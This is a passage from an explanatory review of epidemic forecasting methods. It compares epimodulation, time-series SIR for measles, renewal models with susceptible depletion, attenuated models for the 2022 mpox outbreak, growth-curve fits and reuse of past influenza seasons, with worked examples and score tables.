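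This result also shows that epimodulation can work on a forecast that does not come from an empirical model, although the link to the SIR derivation is then weaker. When some forecasts in the ensemble already allow for depletion, the ensemble average no longer represents what would happen with a constant supply of susceptible people. Fitting a smaller θ can adjust for this, but θ then measures the overshoot left in the ensemble and no longer has a clear meaning as depletion.

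### The real-time record

When researchers test a method on past data, they can adjust it until it works, sometimes without noticing. Forecasts submitted to a hub in real time can't be adjusted this way. In the first half of 2022, Gibson and colleagues submitted an uncorrected spline model to FluSight, where it did worse than the persistence baseline and overpredicted around peaks. They then designed an early version of epimodulation and submitted a corrected spline to the COVID-19 hub from February 2022 to February 2024, and to FluSight for the 2022–23 season.

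Their scores are average WIS values:

| Forecasts submitted | Persistence baseline | Spline | Hub ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, January–June 2022, uncorrected | 22.3 | 30.0 | 19.6 |
| Influenza, October 2022–May 2023, corrected | 123.1 | 117.4 | 90.2 |
| COVID-19, February 2022–February 2024, corrected | 24.8 | 19.6 | 14.6 |

The uncorrected influenza spline scored 35% worse than the baseline, and the corrected one scored 5% better than the baseline the following season. The corrected COVID-19 spline beat its baseline by 21%. In both cases, the ensemble beat the corrected model by roughly a quarter.

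Epimodulation probably doesn't explain the whole change in the influenza results, because the two versions forecast different seasons and models in general did better against the baseline in the second. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports results for ten individual models in both seasons, and all ten improved relative to the baseline. Their relative WIS typically fell by about 14%. The spline's score, divided by the baseline's, fell by 29%, more than for most of the others. As a rough estimate, the season accounts for about half of the spline's improvement, and epimodulation, along with any other changes the team made, accounts for the rest.

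The COVID-19 record is longer, with more than 133,000 individual forecasts, and it shows that a corrected spline can be a respectable forecasting model. But it has no uncorrected spline from the same period for comparison, so it can't show how much of the accuracy came from the correction.

A percentage improvement like those in the retrospective tests, even a large one, may leave a poor model no better at a peak than the baseline, which repeats the last observed value. For influenza in early 2022, the uncorrected spline had a WIS of 30.0. Cutting that by a quarter would have given 22.5, about the same as the baseline's 22.3.

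The early version did not estimate θ by cross-validation, which Gibson and colleagues later found would have improved the forecasts further. The evidence for the current version is therefore retrospective, and they advise forecasters to test it on past data for their own disease and place before using it in a live outbreak.

### Bias correction with an epidemic's shape

Gibson and colleagues describe epimodulation as a "constrained bias correction". The method uses past forecasts to estimate how much to lower new ones, with a multiplier that must stay between 0 and 1. Forecasts commonly overpredict peaks, for several reasons that are hard to separate, and Gibson and colleagues do not insist that susceptible depletion causes the errors the method removes, even though they derive it from the SIR model. They compare it with similar corrections in weather and climate forecasting, which have improved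 accuracy significantly.

In the UT Austin release, Lauren Ancel Meyers, one of the method's developers, says that the correction builds in the expectation that the curve will bend as immunity grows, and also that epidemics slow because people change their behaviour. The looser interpretation is easier to defend, because case counts alone can't separate the two causes and a forecaster predicting three weeks ahead may not need to separate them. If people reliably become more cautious as admissions rise, a factor that shrinks with cumulative admissions will capture some of that effect too.

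The weakness of this view is that it assumes a past bias will persist. If the last two waves ended because governments closed schools and workplaces, θ will include the effect of those closures. If governments don't respond this way to the next wave, the corrected forecast will turn down too early, and the forecaster won't be able to tell from the fitted value. A mechanistic model with a separate term for contacts would at least let the forecaster remove the effect of the closures.

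If epimodulation is a bias correction, a simpler correction with no epidemiological basis might work nearly as well. One such correction shrinks every forecast by a fixed proportion for each week ahead, regardless of the number of admissions. Shrinking the straight-line forecast from week 6 at a continuous rate of 0.18 a week gives 493, 474, 449 and 419, with an MAE of 46, not much worse than the depletion factor's 33. The two corrections differ more early in the wave, when few people are being admitted. In week 2, the simple rule would cut the four-week forecast by 51%, and the depletion factor with a θ of 0.00025 would cut it by 24%. That forecast was already too low, so the smaller cut does less harm. The sum in the exponent is therefore useful mainly because it weakens the correction when counts are low, which would help whatever causes epidemics to peak.

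The method could include other regular influences besides depletion. Gibson and colleagues mention seasons and the evolution of the pathogen, provided there are enough data to estimate their effects. However, each added influence would need its own parameter, and part of the appeal of the present version is that it has only one, which can be estimated from a few earlier waves.

The developers' claims are hardest to reconcile for new diseases. In the release, Meyers suggests that the approach could be applied to Ebola, mpox, bird flu and even pathogens that have yet to emerge. The preprint is more cautious and names the first months of COVID-19 and the 2022 mpox outbreak as cases where data from earlier waves may not exist. A forecaster could borrow θ from another disease, but θ reflects how many people in a particular population can catch the disease and what share of them enter hospital,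 and neither is known yet for a new pathogen.

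## Susceptible depletion inside autoregressive and renewal models

Epimodulation corrects a forecast after a model has produced it, so it doesn't account for how depletion compounds from one round of infections to the next. A forecaster can account for this by building depletion into the equation that calculates each count from past counts, so that each step of the forecast starts from a reduced count. For simulated City A, an SIR-type equation with the right population, transmission rate and recovery rate would reproduce the whole curve, which no single value of θ could do.

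Such an equation requires the number of susceptible people, which nobody observes. Modellers found a good way to reconstruct that number for one disease, measles before vaccination.

### Time-series SIR and measles

Finkenstädt and Grenfell (2000), in *Time series modelling of childhood diseases*, fitted a discrete-time epidemic model to measles reports from England and Wales between 1944 and 1964. The method is now known as time-series SIR. Becker and Grenfell (2017), in *tsiR*, a paper on software for fitting it, write the main equation on a log scale:

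$$\log I_{t+1} = \log \beta_{t+1} + \log S_t + \alpha \log I_t$$

Here I is the expected number of cases in a two-week period, S the number of susceptible people, and β a transmission rate that repeats every year. The exponent α is usually just below 1. Without the term log S, this would be an ordinary autoregression on log cases with a seasonal effect. A second equation keeps count of the susceptible people, with B for births:

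$$S_{t+1} = S_t + B_t - I_{t+1}$$

Suppose a city has 40,000 susceptible children, 700 births every two weeks and 2,000 measles cases in the latest two weeks. Each case currently leads to 1.5 more. With α set to 1 and no seasonal variation, the forecast runs as follows:

| Two-week period | Susceptible at start | New cases per earlier case | Cases | Cases without depletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
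| 1 | 40,000 | 1.50 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 37,700 | 1.41 | 4,240 | 4,500 |
| 3 | 34,200 | 1.28 | 5,430 | 6,750 |
| 4 | 29,400 | 1.10 | 5,990 | 10,130 |
| 5 | 24,100 | 0.90 | 5,420 | 15,190 |
| 6 | 19,400 | 0.73 | 3,950 | 22,780 |

The forecast peaks in the fourth period. The version without depletion predicts that about 62,000 children will have been infected by the end of the sixth, although only 44,200 were susceptible at the start or born since.

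To reconstruct S, modellers compare births with reported cases. Before vaccination, nearly every child eventually caught measles, so over 10 to 20 years the number of infections roughly equals the number of births. If a city had 400,000 births over that time and doctors reported 200,000 cases, they must have reported about half of all infections. The modeller can then correct each case count for under-reporting and track S by adding births and subtracting infections. If doctors report 200 cases in two weeks, about 400 children have caught measles, and with 700 births the susceptible pool grows by about 300. If they report 2,000 cases with the same number of births, about 4,000 children have caught it and the pool shrinks by about 3,300.

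The balance shows how S rises and falls but not its average level. The software tries different averages and keeps the one that makes the main equation fit best. Some analysts instead fix the average at 3.5% of the population, a figure from the British data.

Measles suits this method unusually well. Bjørnstad, Finkenstädt and Grenfell (2002), in *Dynamics of measles epidemics*, explain that infection gives effectively lifelong immunity and that 95% of people in British cities had caught the disease by age 15. An infection lasts about two weeks, matching the model's time step. Reporting was compulsory from 1944, and the estimated reporting rate was just over 50%. They studied 60 cities, each with 598 two-week counts. They ended the analysis in 1966 because births alone no longer determined the number of susceptible children once mass vaccination began.

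In a companion paper, *Dynamics of measles epidemics*, Grenfell, Bjørnstad and Finkenstädt (2002) report a correlation of 0.98 between the model's predictions for London two weeks ahead and the actual cases. When they started the model in early 1944 and let it run for about 20 years without correcting it with later case counts, the correlation was still 0.84. That run was not a true forecast, since they had estimated the transmission rates from the same period and supplied the actual births.

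The model also reproduced London's shift from smaller measles epidemics every year, during the baby boom of the late 1940s, to large ones mostly every second year from about 1950. More births replace susceptible children faster, so the next epidemic can come sooner. A seasonal ARIMA model that copies the previous year would have tended to forecast a large epidemic after each large one, when few susceptible children were left.

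Prediction was much harder in small towns, where measles often died out and returned only when someone brought it in from elsewhere. The model still predicted the next two weeks fairly well there, but not the timing and size of outbreaks years ahead. Even in London, small random differences tended to grow while cases were rising and shrink as they fell. Forecasting from the growth phase is therefore still difficult, even with a good model of depletion.

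Researchers have since used the method for whooping cough, mumps and other childhood diseases. *Identifying climatic drivers of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) seasonality in Antananarivo, Madagascar* uses it to study how RSV transmission varies through the year. According to the paper, the two critical assumptions are that infections add up to births over a long period and that the infectious period equals the interval between data points. The first assumption is less secure for RSV than for measles because people can catch RSV repeatedly. It fails for influenza and COVID-19 because the viruses change and many adults become susceptible again as their immunity fades. For these diseases, modellers have to estimate or assume the number of susceptible people in some other way.

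### Renewal models with a limited population

The renewal equation offers a place to put that number. If everyone mixes evenly, the SIR model implies multiplying the equation's usual result by the share of people who have not yet been infected:

$$I_t = R_t\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{s<t} I_s}{N}\right)\sum_{\tau} g_\tau\, I_{t-\tau}$$

N is the population size, and g gives the weights on earlier infections. In this version, R_t is the reproduction number before depletion. If 20% of the population has been infected, an R_t of 1.5 is effectively 1.2.

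EpiNow2, one of the renewal models that overshot COVID-19 peaks in the United States, has an optional adjustment of a different form. Its documentation, *Model definition*, gives the formula as

$$I_t = S_t\left(1 - e^{-R_t\lambda_t/S_t}\right)$$

where λ is the weighted average of earlier infections. By default, the software applies this only to the forecast period, since the latest estimate of R_t already reflects past depletion.

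The documented formula slows an epidemic much less than the SIR model does. Suppose 50,000 people are susceptible at the forecast origin, R_t is 1.5, and 40,000 are still susceptible on a later day when λ is 1,000. In an SIR model, R_t would have fallen by a fifth, giving 1,200 infections that day. The EpiNow2 formula gives 1,472, only 2% below the unadjusted 1,500. It keeps forecast daily infections from exceeding the number of people still susceptible, but does little to make the peak earlier.

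Both adjustments also need the number of infections rather than reported cases. EpiNow2 assumes by default that health authorities report every infection. If they report one in ten and the forecaster leaves this setting unchanged, the model treats a population in which 20% of people have been infected as if only 2% had. A forecaster can correct for under-reporting by supplying or estimating the reporting rate, but that rate is hard to infer from case counts alone.

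### Infection feedback on R_t

A looser approach lets recent infections push R_t down without counting susceptible people. CDC's *Model overview* describes this for wwinference, a program that forecasts hospital admissions from past admissions and the amount of virus in wastewater. The program starts with an unadjusted reproduction number, written here as R^u, and multiplies it by a damping term:

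$$R_t = R^u_t\,\exp\left(-\kappa\sum_{\tau=1}^{15} g_\tau\, I_{t-\tau}\right)$$

I is now the share of the population newly infected each day, and κ sets the strength of the feedback. CDC bases the term on a 2018 Ebola forecasting model by Asher and justifies it as the combined effect of immunity, changes in behaviour and public health measures. The exponential resembles epimodulation's depletion factor, but it acts on R_t, so lowering R_t on one day also reduces infections on later days.

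For COVID-19, the default prior for κ has a median of about 90. It is based on model fits for five states between March 2023 and March 2024, much as θ in epimodulation is estimated from earlier waves. If 0.1% of the population has been infected each day, a κ of 90 lowers R_t by about 9%. That infection rate corresponds to roughly one daily hospital admission per 100,000 people, under the program's starting assumption that around 1% of infected people are admitted. If 0.5% has been infected each day, R_t falls by 36%, enough to take it from 1.5 to 0.96.

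However, feedback from recent infections tends to produce a plateau. If the unadjusted reproduction number stays at 1.5, the damped R_t reaches 1 when about 0.45% of the population is being infected each day. Infections then level off near that rate, because any fall in infections weakens the damping and lets R_t rise. Susceptible depletion builds up over the whole epidemic and doesn't ease when infections fall, so it can keep driving them down. A plateau is a reasonable forecast when cautious people relax as soon as the danger recedes, but it misses the decline that follows when immunity is the main cause of the slowdown.

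The program can still forecast a decline if R^u itself falls. It assumes that R^u will keep changing in the same direction as it has recently, but by less each week. If R^u dropped from 1.4 to 1.3 last week and each further change is half the previous one on a log scale, R^u settles at about 1.21. As with a damped trend in an empirical model, the decline may level off before the reproduction number falls below 1.

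### How uneven contacts speed up depletion

The population adjustment above assumes that each infection removes an average person from the susceptible pool, but early in many epidemics, the people who get infected have far more contacts than average.

Suppose 10% of a population have ten partners each and the other 90% have one. If people meet partners in proportion to how active those partners are, someone with ten partners is ten times as likely as someone with one to meet an infected person and, once infected, can infect ten times as many people. The active group's contribution to transmission is therefore 0.1 × 10², or 10, compared with 0.9 × 1², or 0.9, for everyone else.

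By the time half of the active group has been infected, about 7% of everyone else has been too, which brings the total to 11% of the population. Under even mixing, this would lower a reproduction number of 2 to 1.78. Here it falls to about 1.07, because immunity is concentrated among the people who did most to sustain the epidemic. An epidemic can therefore peak while the great majority of people are still susceptible.

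The exponent α in time-series SIR corrects slightly for uneven mixing. *Comparing and linking machine learning and semi-mechanistic models* fixes it at 0.98 for measles and explains that it also corrects for modeling a continuous process in two-week steps. With an α of 0.97, a tenfold rise in cases reduces the number of new infections per case by about 7%. This reduction is much too small for a disease that spreads mainly through a few highly connected people.

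Mpox in 2022 was such a disease. Outside the regions where the virus was already established, sustained transmission was almost exclusively among men who have sex with men. William Green and colleagues, in *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes*, cite simulations based on a British survey in which about 1% of these men had more than 100 partners in a year. Green and colleagues used the outbreak and simulated epidemics to test how forecasters should account for the resulting fall in R_t.

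### Five ways to continue an epidemic

The simplest of the five models has no transmission equation. The other four use the renewal equation with a population adjustment that assumes even mixing, and they differ in how R_t changes beyond that adjustment.

| Model | What it assumes about the coming weeks |
|---|---|
| Log random walk | Cases stay near their current level, with growing uncertainty |
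| Random-walk R_t | R_t stays near its latest estimate |
| Drifting R_t | R_t wanders, but tends to fall by a fixed percentage every three days |
| Attack-rate decline | R_t falls as the infected share of the population grows |
| Sigmoid decline | R_t falls along a reversed S-shaped curve as time passes |

The last three add attenuation, a built-in decline in R_t. Green and colleagues trace the drifting version to Asher's Ebola model, which CDC also credits. If R_t starts at 1.5 and drifts down by 5% every three days, it reaches 1 after about 24 days.

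In the attack-rate model, A is the share of the population infected so far:

$$R_t = R_f + (R_0 - R_f)\,e^{-\delta A_t}$$

R_t starts at R_0 and falls towards a floor, R_f, which represents the transmission that continues between regular partners. The decline begins with the first infections because these are concentrated among highly connected people.

The sigmoid model replaces the infected share with the calendar:

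$$R_t = R_f + \frac{R_0 - R_f}{1 + e^{-\delta(m - t)}}$$

R_t stays near R_0 at first, falls halfway to its floor by time m, and eventually levels off near that floor. The curve is S-shaped because the disease spreads early on through one-time partners, then shifts to regular partnerships once many of the most active people are immune.

With an R_0 of 3 and a floor of 0.8, an attack-rate model with δ = 50 brings R_t to 1 when 4.8% of the population has been infected. A sigmoid model with δ = 0.1 a day and a midpoint on day 60 does so on day 83, however many people have been infected by then. (Both figures leave out the population adjustment for even mixing.)

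### The test on simulated networks

Green and colleagues simulated epidemics on 160 networks, in which each point is a person and each link is a possible route of infection. In 30 homogeneous networks, everyone had the same number of links. In 30 heterogeneous networks, most people had few links and a small number had up to several hundred. The other 100 networks were more realistic. They included separate one-time and regular partners and sexual roles, and they varied in how strongly people tended to choose partners who lived nearby or were about as active as themselves.

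For every epidemic, they made forecasts on ten dates, from when 5% of all infections had occurred to when 95% had. They scored each forecast on the number of cases 22 to 28 days later, because all the models tend to be accurate in the first week.

The score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far the whole forecast distribution lies from the outcome and equals the absolute error if the forecast is a single number. Lower is better. Green and colleagues calculated it both in cases and on a log scale, which measures relative error. The log scores are in brackets:

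| Model | Homogeneous | Heterogeneous | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log random walk | 429 (0.67) | 116 (0.80) | 294 (0.47) |
| Random-walk R_t | 86 (0.13) | 370 (0.77) | 910 (0.67) |
| Drifting R_t | 249 (0.40) | 123 (0.39) | 352 (0.34) |
| Attack-rate decline | 459 (0.74) | 87 (0.60) | 156 (0.25) |
| Sigmoid decline | 400 (0.64) | 62 (0.37) | 125 (0.23) |

The ranking reverses between the first two columns. In homogeneous networks, random-walk R_t was by far the best because its population adjustment already described the depletion correctly. The sigmoid model added a further decline, which counted the depletion twice, and its error was nearly five times as large. In heterogeneous networks, the population adjustment was far too weak because it assumes even mixing, and random-walk R_t had six times the error of the sigmoid model.

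A forecaster therefore needs to know roughly how uneven contacts are before choosing a model. The networks differ in size, which affects scores measured in cases, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

In the realistic networks, both the attack-rate and sigmoid models did well. The sigmoid model's error was 20% lower than the attack-rate model's when measured in cases, but only slightly lower on the log scale. The test favoured these models because depletion was the only reason R_t fell, and the simulated networks had the same division between one-time and regular partners that inspired the sigmoid curve. Green and colleagues also gave the renewal models the exact population size and timing of transmission, neither of which a forecaster would know in a new outbreak.

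The errors depended on when the forecast was made. The log random walk was too low early in the epidemic and too high later, as expected of a forecast with no trend. The random-walk R_t model was too high throughout. The attack-rate and sigmoid models tended to be too low on the first three forecast dates and slightly too high later.

The early errors may occur because early data contain little information about how quickly R_t will fall, so the estimate stays close to the range the modellers assumed beforehand. This can make the modelled R_t fall too soon. Green and colleagues did not test how much the results would change under other assumptions.

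### The test on five cities

They then applied the models to the first mpox wave of 2022 in five cities, again scoring the fourth week:

| Model | Barcelona | London | Madrid | New York | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log random walk | 119 (0.49) | 66 (0.54) | 88 (0.38) | 303 (0.61) | 42 (0.70) |
| Random-walk R_t | 970 (1.57) | 381 (1.11) | 474 (0.89) | 1,220 (1.02) | 248 (1.19) |
| Drifting R_t | 158 (0.47) | 48 (0.34) | 57 (0.30) | 295 (0.61) | 20 (0.35) |
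| Attack-rate decline | 137 (0.36) | 439 (1.05) | 265 (0.78) | 970 (0.88) | 277 (0.93) |
| Sigmoid decline | 83 (0.30) | 28 (0.23) | 56 (0.37) | 180 (0.30) | 17 (0.32) |

Measured in cases, the sigmoid model had the lowest error in all five cities, 30% to 60% below that of the log random walk. On the log scale, it had the lowest error in every city except Madrid, where drifting R_t did better. A single-number forecast that is wrong by a factor of about 1.35 gets a log score of 0.30. Random-walk R_t scored 1.57 in Barcelona, equivalent to being wrong by a factor of nearly five.

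Random-walk R_t, a mechanistic model that uses a renewal equation with even-mixing depletion, was less accurate in every city than the log random walk, which assumes that cases will stay about the same. In New York, the average error of random-walk R_t around the peak exceeded 4,000 cases.

A cruder method, drifting R_t, achieved much of the sigmoid model's advantage. In Madrid and San Francisco, its error in cases was almost the same as the sigmoid model's, even though it assumes nothing about the shape of the decline except its direction. It was clearly worse in Barcelona and New York, so the S-shape may still help.

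Testing the model in five cities adds limited evidence because the outbreaks were similar. The same virus reached all five within months, among men who were hearing similar warnings, and each wave rose and fell once. A model that happened to suit that summer's outbreak could do well in every city. Green and colleagues also ran the test afterwards, so they did not have to deal with missing recent reports.

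### Why the attack-rate model failed in most cities

The attack-rate model follows the theory of depletion most closely because it makes R_t fall as people are infected. It ranked second to the sigmoid model in the realistic simulations, but its error in London was about 16 times the sigmoid model's. It also did worse than random-walk R_t, which has no attenuation, in both London and San Francisco.

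In the simulations, infections removed the most connected people, so R_t fell steadily as the infected share grew, and the model could estimate δ from that relationship. In the cities, chance variation in the early counts probably hid the relationship. Green and colleagues think the model therefore underestimated δ and predicted too slow a fall in R_t. Its forecasts were much too high before the peak and improved markedly once more data had accumulated. The exception was Barcelona, where it had the second-best log score of the five models.

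Underestimating δ has a large effect. In the earlier example, R_t reached 1 when 4.8% of the population had been infected. If δ is 25 instead of 50, R_t reaches 1 at 9.6%. The forecast epidemic therefore has to infect twice as many people before it peaks, and during exponential growth, new cases double along with the total.

Another possible reason is that transmission fell because of vaccination campaigns, which started on particular dates, and because men changed their behaviour in response to news and official warnings. If so, the number of local infections would be a poor guide to when R_t would fall, but a model based on the calendar could follow the decline without including its cause.

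The sigmoid model also had to estimate its decline from sparse early data, so it isn't obvious why it did so much better. This may be partly because of the assumptions that Green and colleagues chose for the midpoint and speed of the decline. If these placed the decline at about the right time for an outbreak lasting a few months, the model would have forecast a peak before the data showed one. The same assumptions would still be useful in the next similar outbreak, but the model might do badly in a longer one.

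### What the sigmoid can say about the cause

Green and colleagues derived the sigmoid curve from the depletion of highly connected people, but time is the only variable in its equation. Any cause that lowers transmission gradually over the same weeks would produce a similar fit. Depletion was the only possible cause in the simulations, so they show that the curve can describe depletion well, but not that depletion ended the real outbreaks. Vaccination and changes in behaviour could equally explain the model's success in those outbreaks.

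Case counts alone aren't enough to tell these causes apart, so Green and colleagues suggest also tracking how many partners the same people have over time.

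## Curve shape from growth formulas, past seasons and neural-network training

The sigmoid model forecast mpox fairly well even though its equation doesn't include a cause for the fall in transmission. Forecasters can also leave out R_t altogether and take the shape of an epidemic's rise and fall from a growth formula, earlier seasons or the examples used to train a neural network. This mostly avoids estimating how many people are susceptible, but that shape may not match the epidemic being forecast.

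### Logistic, Richards and Gompertz curves

The simplest growth formula is the logistic curve. If C is the number of cases so far and K the number by the end of the epidemic, new cases per day are

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = rC\left(1 - \frac{C}{K}\right)$$

Growth starts out exponential at rate r and slows as C approaches K. New cases peak at rK/4, when half of the eventual cases have occurred, and then fall exactly as fast as they rose.

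The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, used a similarly symmetric curve for some of the most widely quoted forecasts of the first COVID-19 wave. It fitted an S-shaped curve to each state's cumulative deaths, so that daily deaths formed a bell whose decline mirrored its rise. The final toll on this curve is twice the cumulative toll at the peak. When daily deaths peaked in mid-April 2020, the United States had recorded about 30,000 deaths, and IHME was forecasting about 60,000 by early August, a total the country passed before the end of April.

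IHME predicted the date of the national peak roughly correctly but got the decline wrong. Lockdowns had pushed R_t only a little below 1, so deaths fell much more slowly than they had risen. In early May, IHME added a transmission model and raised its forecast to about 134,000 deaths. More than 150,000 people had died by early August.

Other formulas allow a lopsided curve. The Richards curve adds an exponent a, and the Gompertz curve replaces the last term with a logarithm:

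$$\frac{dC}{dt} = rC\left[1 - \left(\frac{C}{K}\right)^a\right], \qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = rC\,\ln\frac{K}{C}$$

With a = 1, the Richards curve is logistic. With a = 0.5, it peaks after 44% of the eventual cases, and with a = 2, after 58%. The Gompertz curve peaks after 37% and has a long decline. (An exponential forecast corrected by epimodulation is a Gompertz curve run backwards, with a slow rise and a fast fall.)

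A more flexible shape does not make K easier to estimate. In *Long-term forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic*, Martinez, Aragon and Nunes (2020) fitted Richards curves to cases in the Brazilian states of São Paulo and Ceará. With data up to July 8, 2020, the curves closely followed the observed totals. For São Paulo, the fit implied a total of about 2.3 million cases and a peak on August 28. But both estimates swung widely when they repeated the fit with data ending on different dates between April and July. In late May, a dip in reported cases, probably due to delays, made the peak seem close in both states, but cases then jumped. In Ceará, the forecast made on June 10 was more pessimistic than the one made on June 29. Martinez and colleagues conclude that S-shaped curves are better for describing an epidemic after it has subsided.

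### New cases against cumulative cases

The logistic equation gives new cases as a function of the total so far, without mentioning the date. On a graph of one against the other, the curve is a parabola that starts at zero, rises to a maximum at K/2 and returns to zero at K. Joceline Lega and Heidi Brown used this near-parabola to forecast outbreaks. Lega (2020), in *Parameter Estimation from ICC curves*, connects it to the SIR model (ICC stands for incidence versus cumulative cases). If C is now the share of the population infected so far, and practically everyone was susceptible at the start, new infections in the SIR model are

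$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \beta\,(1 - C)\left[C + \frac{1}{R_0}\ln(1 - C)\right]$$

For R_0 = 2, this curve is a slightly lopsided arch that peaks when about 45% of the eventual infections have occurred, so a parabola approximates it well.

Plotting new cases against the running total lines up seasons that start at different times, and *Epidemics from the Eye of the Pathogen* reports that different seasons of the same disease then look alike. Constant under-reporting does not change the curve's shape, because if health authorities record one case in ten, both the new cases and the running total shrink tenfold.

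The method works well on the invented series used to compare ARIMA, Holt-Winters and splines. The forecaster plots each week's admissions against the total up to the middle of that week and fits a parabola to the six points. The forecasts for weeks 7 to 10 are 556, 557, 504 and 414, against outcomes of 550, 540, 480 and 390. The MAE is 18 admissions, compared with 235 for the straight line. Lowering the week 6 count from 500 to 490 reduces the week 10 forecast by only about 50.

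Two weeks earlier, the fit is much less stable. With data up to week 4, the parabola peaks at about 620 admissions a week, which is fairly close. If the hospital had reported 320 admissions in week 4 instead of 310, the fitted peak would be about 1,320. Real counts are noisier, so a forecaster would often face this problem closer to the peak as well.

*A two-parameter, minimal-data model to predict dengue cases* (2025) applies the method to an outbreak in Florida. The forecaster fits a parabola to the early weeks, takes the point where it returns to zero as the final size, and then fits a logistic curve over time with that size fixed. Any error in the final size therefore carries over to the height and date of the forecast peak.

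### Adding up sub-epidemics

A single growth curve has one peak, but a national epidemic combines many local ones. Chowell, Tariq and Hyman (2019), in *A novel sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic waves*, therefore add up several overlapping curves. Each follows

$$\frac{dC_i}{dt} = A_i(t)\; r\,C_i^{\,p}\left(1 - \frac{C_i}{K_i}\right)$$

The exponent p, between 0 and 1, allows growth slower than exponential. New cases peak when the cumulative count reaches p/(1 + p) of the eventual total, or a third if p = 0.5. The switch A_i is 0 until the previous sub-epidemic passes a threshold number of cases, and 1 afterwards. Later sub-epidemics can be smaller than the first. If the first has 1,000 cases and sizes decline exponentially at a rate of 0.3, the next two have 741 and 549.

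The sum of the sub-epidemics can have several peaks, a plateau or a long decline. The model forecast the second of two surges in Singapore's SARS outbreak, which single logistic and Richards curves could not do. This flexibility also makes some forecasts ambiguous. Chowell and colleagues acknowledge that different combinations of sub-epidemics can fit the observed cases equally well but lead to different forecasts. At the first peak, the data may not be enough to tell whether another sub-epidemic is about to start.

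In *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*, Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on the amount of virus in sewage. They made 133 weekly forecasts between March 2022 and September 2024, each from the latest ten weeks of data, for the country and four regions. They compared ARIMA, a spline model and other simple methods with models of one or two sub-epidemics, and with ensembles of the best two or three of those.

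ARIMA and the spline model were generally best one and two weeks ahead, and the sub-epidemic ensembles were generally best three and four weeks ahead. Nationally, the best ensemble had a WIS of 0.38 one week ahead, slightly worse than ARIMA's 0.35, but at three weeks it had 0.56 to ARIMA's 0.61. The gap was much larger in the Northeast, at 0.69 to 1.00, but in the South ARIMA still did better at three and four weeks. The overall pattern makes sense because, as with epimodulation, a built-in decline should help most at longer horizons.

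However, the scores are averages over all weeks, so they don't isolate peaks. The reference forecast was a straight line through the last ten weeks, which is easier to beat than persistence. The paper also describes C_i as the level of virus, but C_i can never fall under the paper's equation, so the forecasts presumably use its rate of change, as in the original model.

A model with two sub-epidemics has seven parameters, which is a lot to fit to ten weekly values. The formula that Alhassan and colleagues use to rank models penalises this so heavily that a model with two sub-epidemics ranks above one with a single curve only if its squared error is over 200 times smaller. The ensembles that did best gave the top models equal weight, regardless of how far apart they ranked. This may have helped by keeping more than one possible shape in the forecast.

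### Shifting and stretching past seasons

For influenza, a forecaster can use real curves from earlier winters. Seasonal ARIMA and Holt-Winters reuse these curves, but only at the same time of year. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2014) moves a past curve to a new date and changes its height and pace.

They forecast the percentage of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness. If f is the smoothed curve of a past season, which peaked in week m, the new curve for week i is

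$$g(i) = b + \frac{H - b}{f(m) - b}\left[f\!\left(m + \frac{i - P}{s}\right) - b\right]$$

Here b is the threshold that marks the start of an epidemic, H the new peak height, P the new peak week and s the pace. Suppose the threshold is 2% of visits and a past season peaked at 4%. To give the new curve a peak of 6%, the formula doubles every value's distance from the threshold, so a value of 3% in the past season becomes 4%. If s is 1.25, a point four weeks before the old peak moves to five weeks before the new one.

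Brooks and colleagues generate many such curves. For each one, they randomly choose a past season, a peak height and week from roughly the range of earlier seasons, and a pace between 0.75 and 1.25. They then weight each curve by how well it matches the current season so far. The weighted curves give probabilities for the peak's height and date, as well as a forecast for each week. Early in the season, almost any peak is possible, but the range narrows as data arrive.

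The method was tested by forecasting each of 15 past seasons from the others. Its errors in peak height and week were similar to or lower than those of the best simpler methods, such as averaging the other seasons or finding the past stretches most like recent weeks. SIR curves were also tried in place of real seasons. The test used fully revised data, so it avoided one of the main difficulties of real-time forecasting.

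The method failed in the 2013–14 season. National activity rose suddenly to a peak around the winter holidays, partly because fewer people see a doctor for other reasons then, which raises the percentage of patients with influenza-like illness. By the forecast of January 16, the method had put almost all the weight on altered versions of the 2006–07 season, which had a smaller peak at the holidays and its main peak in early February. The forecasts therefore kept predicting another peak until late in the season. Brooks and colleagues call this "latching".

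Latching is likely because the weights multiply from week to week. Suppose random noise in the weekly data is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and one curve misses the data by 0.2 points each week while another misses by 0.4. The first curve's weight relative to the second then grows by a factor of about 4.5 each week, and after six weeks it has about 8,000 times the weight. Both curves may still predict the next month poorly, and a slightly better fit over the past six weeks is weak evidence of which will do better. Shifting and stretching the curves provides more options, but they still come from about 15 basic shapes.

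How useful past seasons are depends on the disease. *SPATIALEPIBENCH* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026), a standard set of tests for epidemic forecasts, compares persistence with repeating the value from the same week a year earlier. It uses the root mean squared error (RMSE), which penalises large misses more than the MAE does because it squares the errors before averaging them. For influenza-like illness before the pandemic, last year's value did better, with an RMSE of 0.82 against 1.08 for persistence. For deaths from pneumonia, influenza and COVID-19 between 2020 and 2025, persistence did better, with an RMSE of 0.58 against 1.09 for last year's value.

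### Learning only the timing from the past

A more cautious approach uses past seasons for the date of the peak and current data for its height. Henríquez, Báez and colleagues (2026) do this for children's hospitals in Santiago, Chile, in *Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model*. Their software smooths daily admissions and issues an alert when growth is speeding up fastest. It then adds the average time between alert and peak in earlier years to the date of the alert. If the alert comes on May 10 and past peaks followed 40 days later on average, the first forecast is June 19.

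The software also fits a seasonal SIR model to the current year and combines the resulting peak date with the one based on past seasons. The date from past seasons is supposed to get the most weight at first and the SIR date the most later, but the printed formula for the weights does the opposite, probably by mistake. The software gives no peak height until growth in admissions has started to slow.

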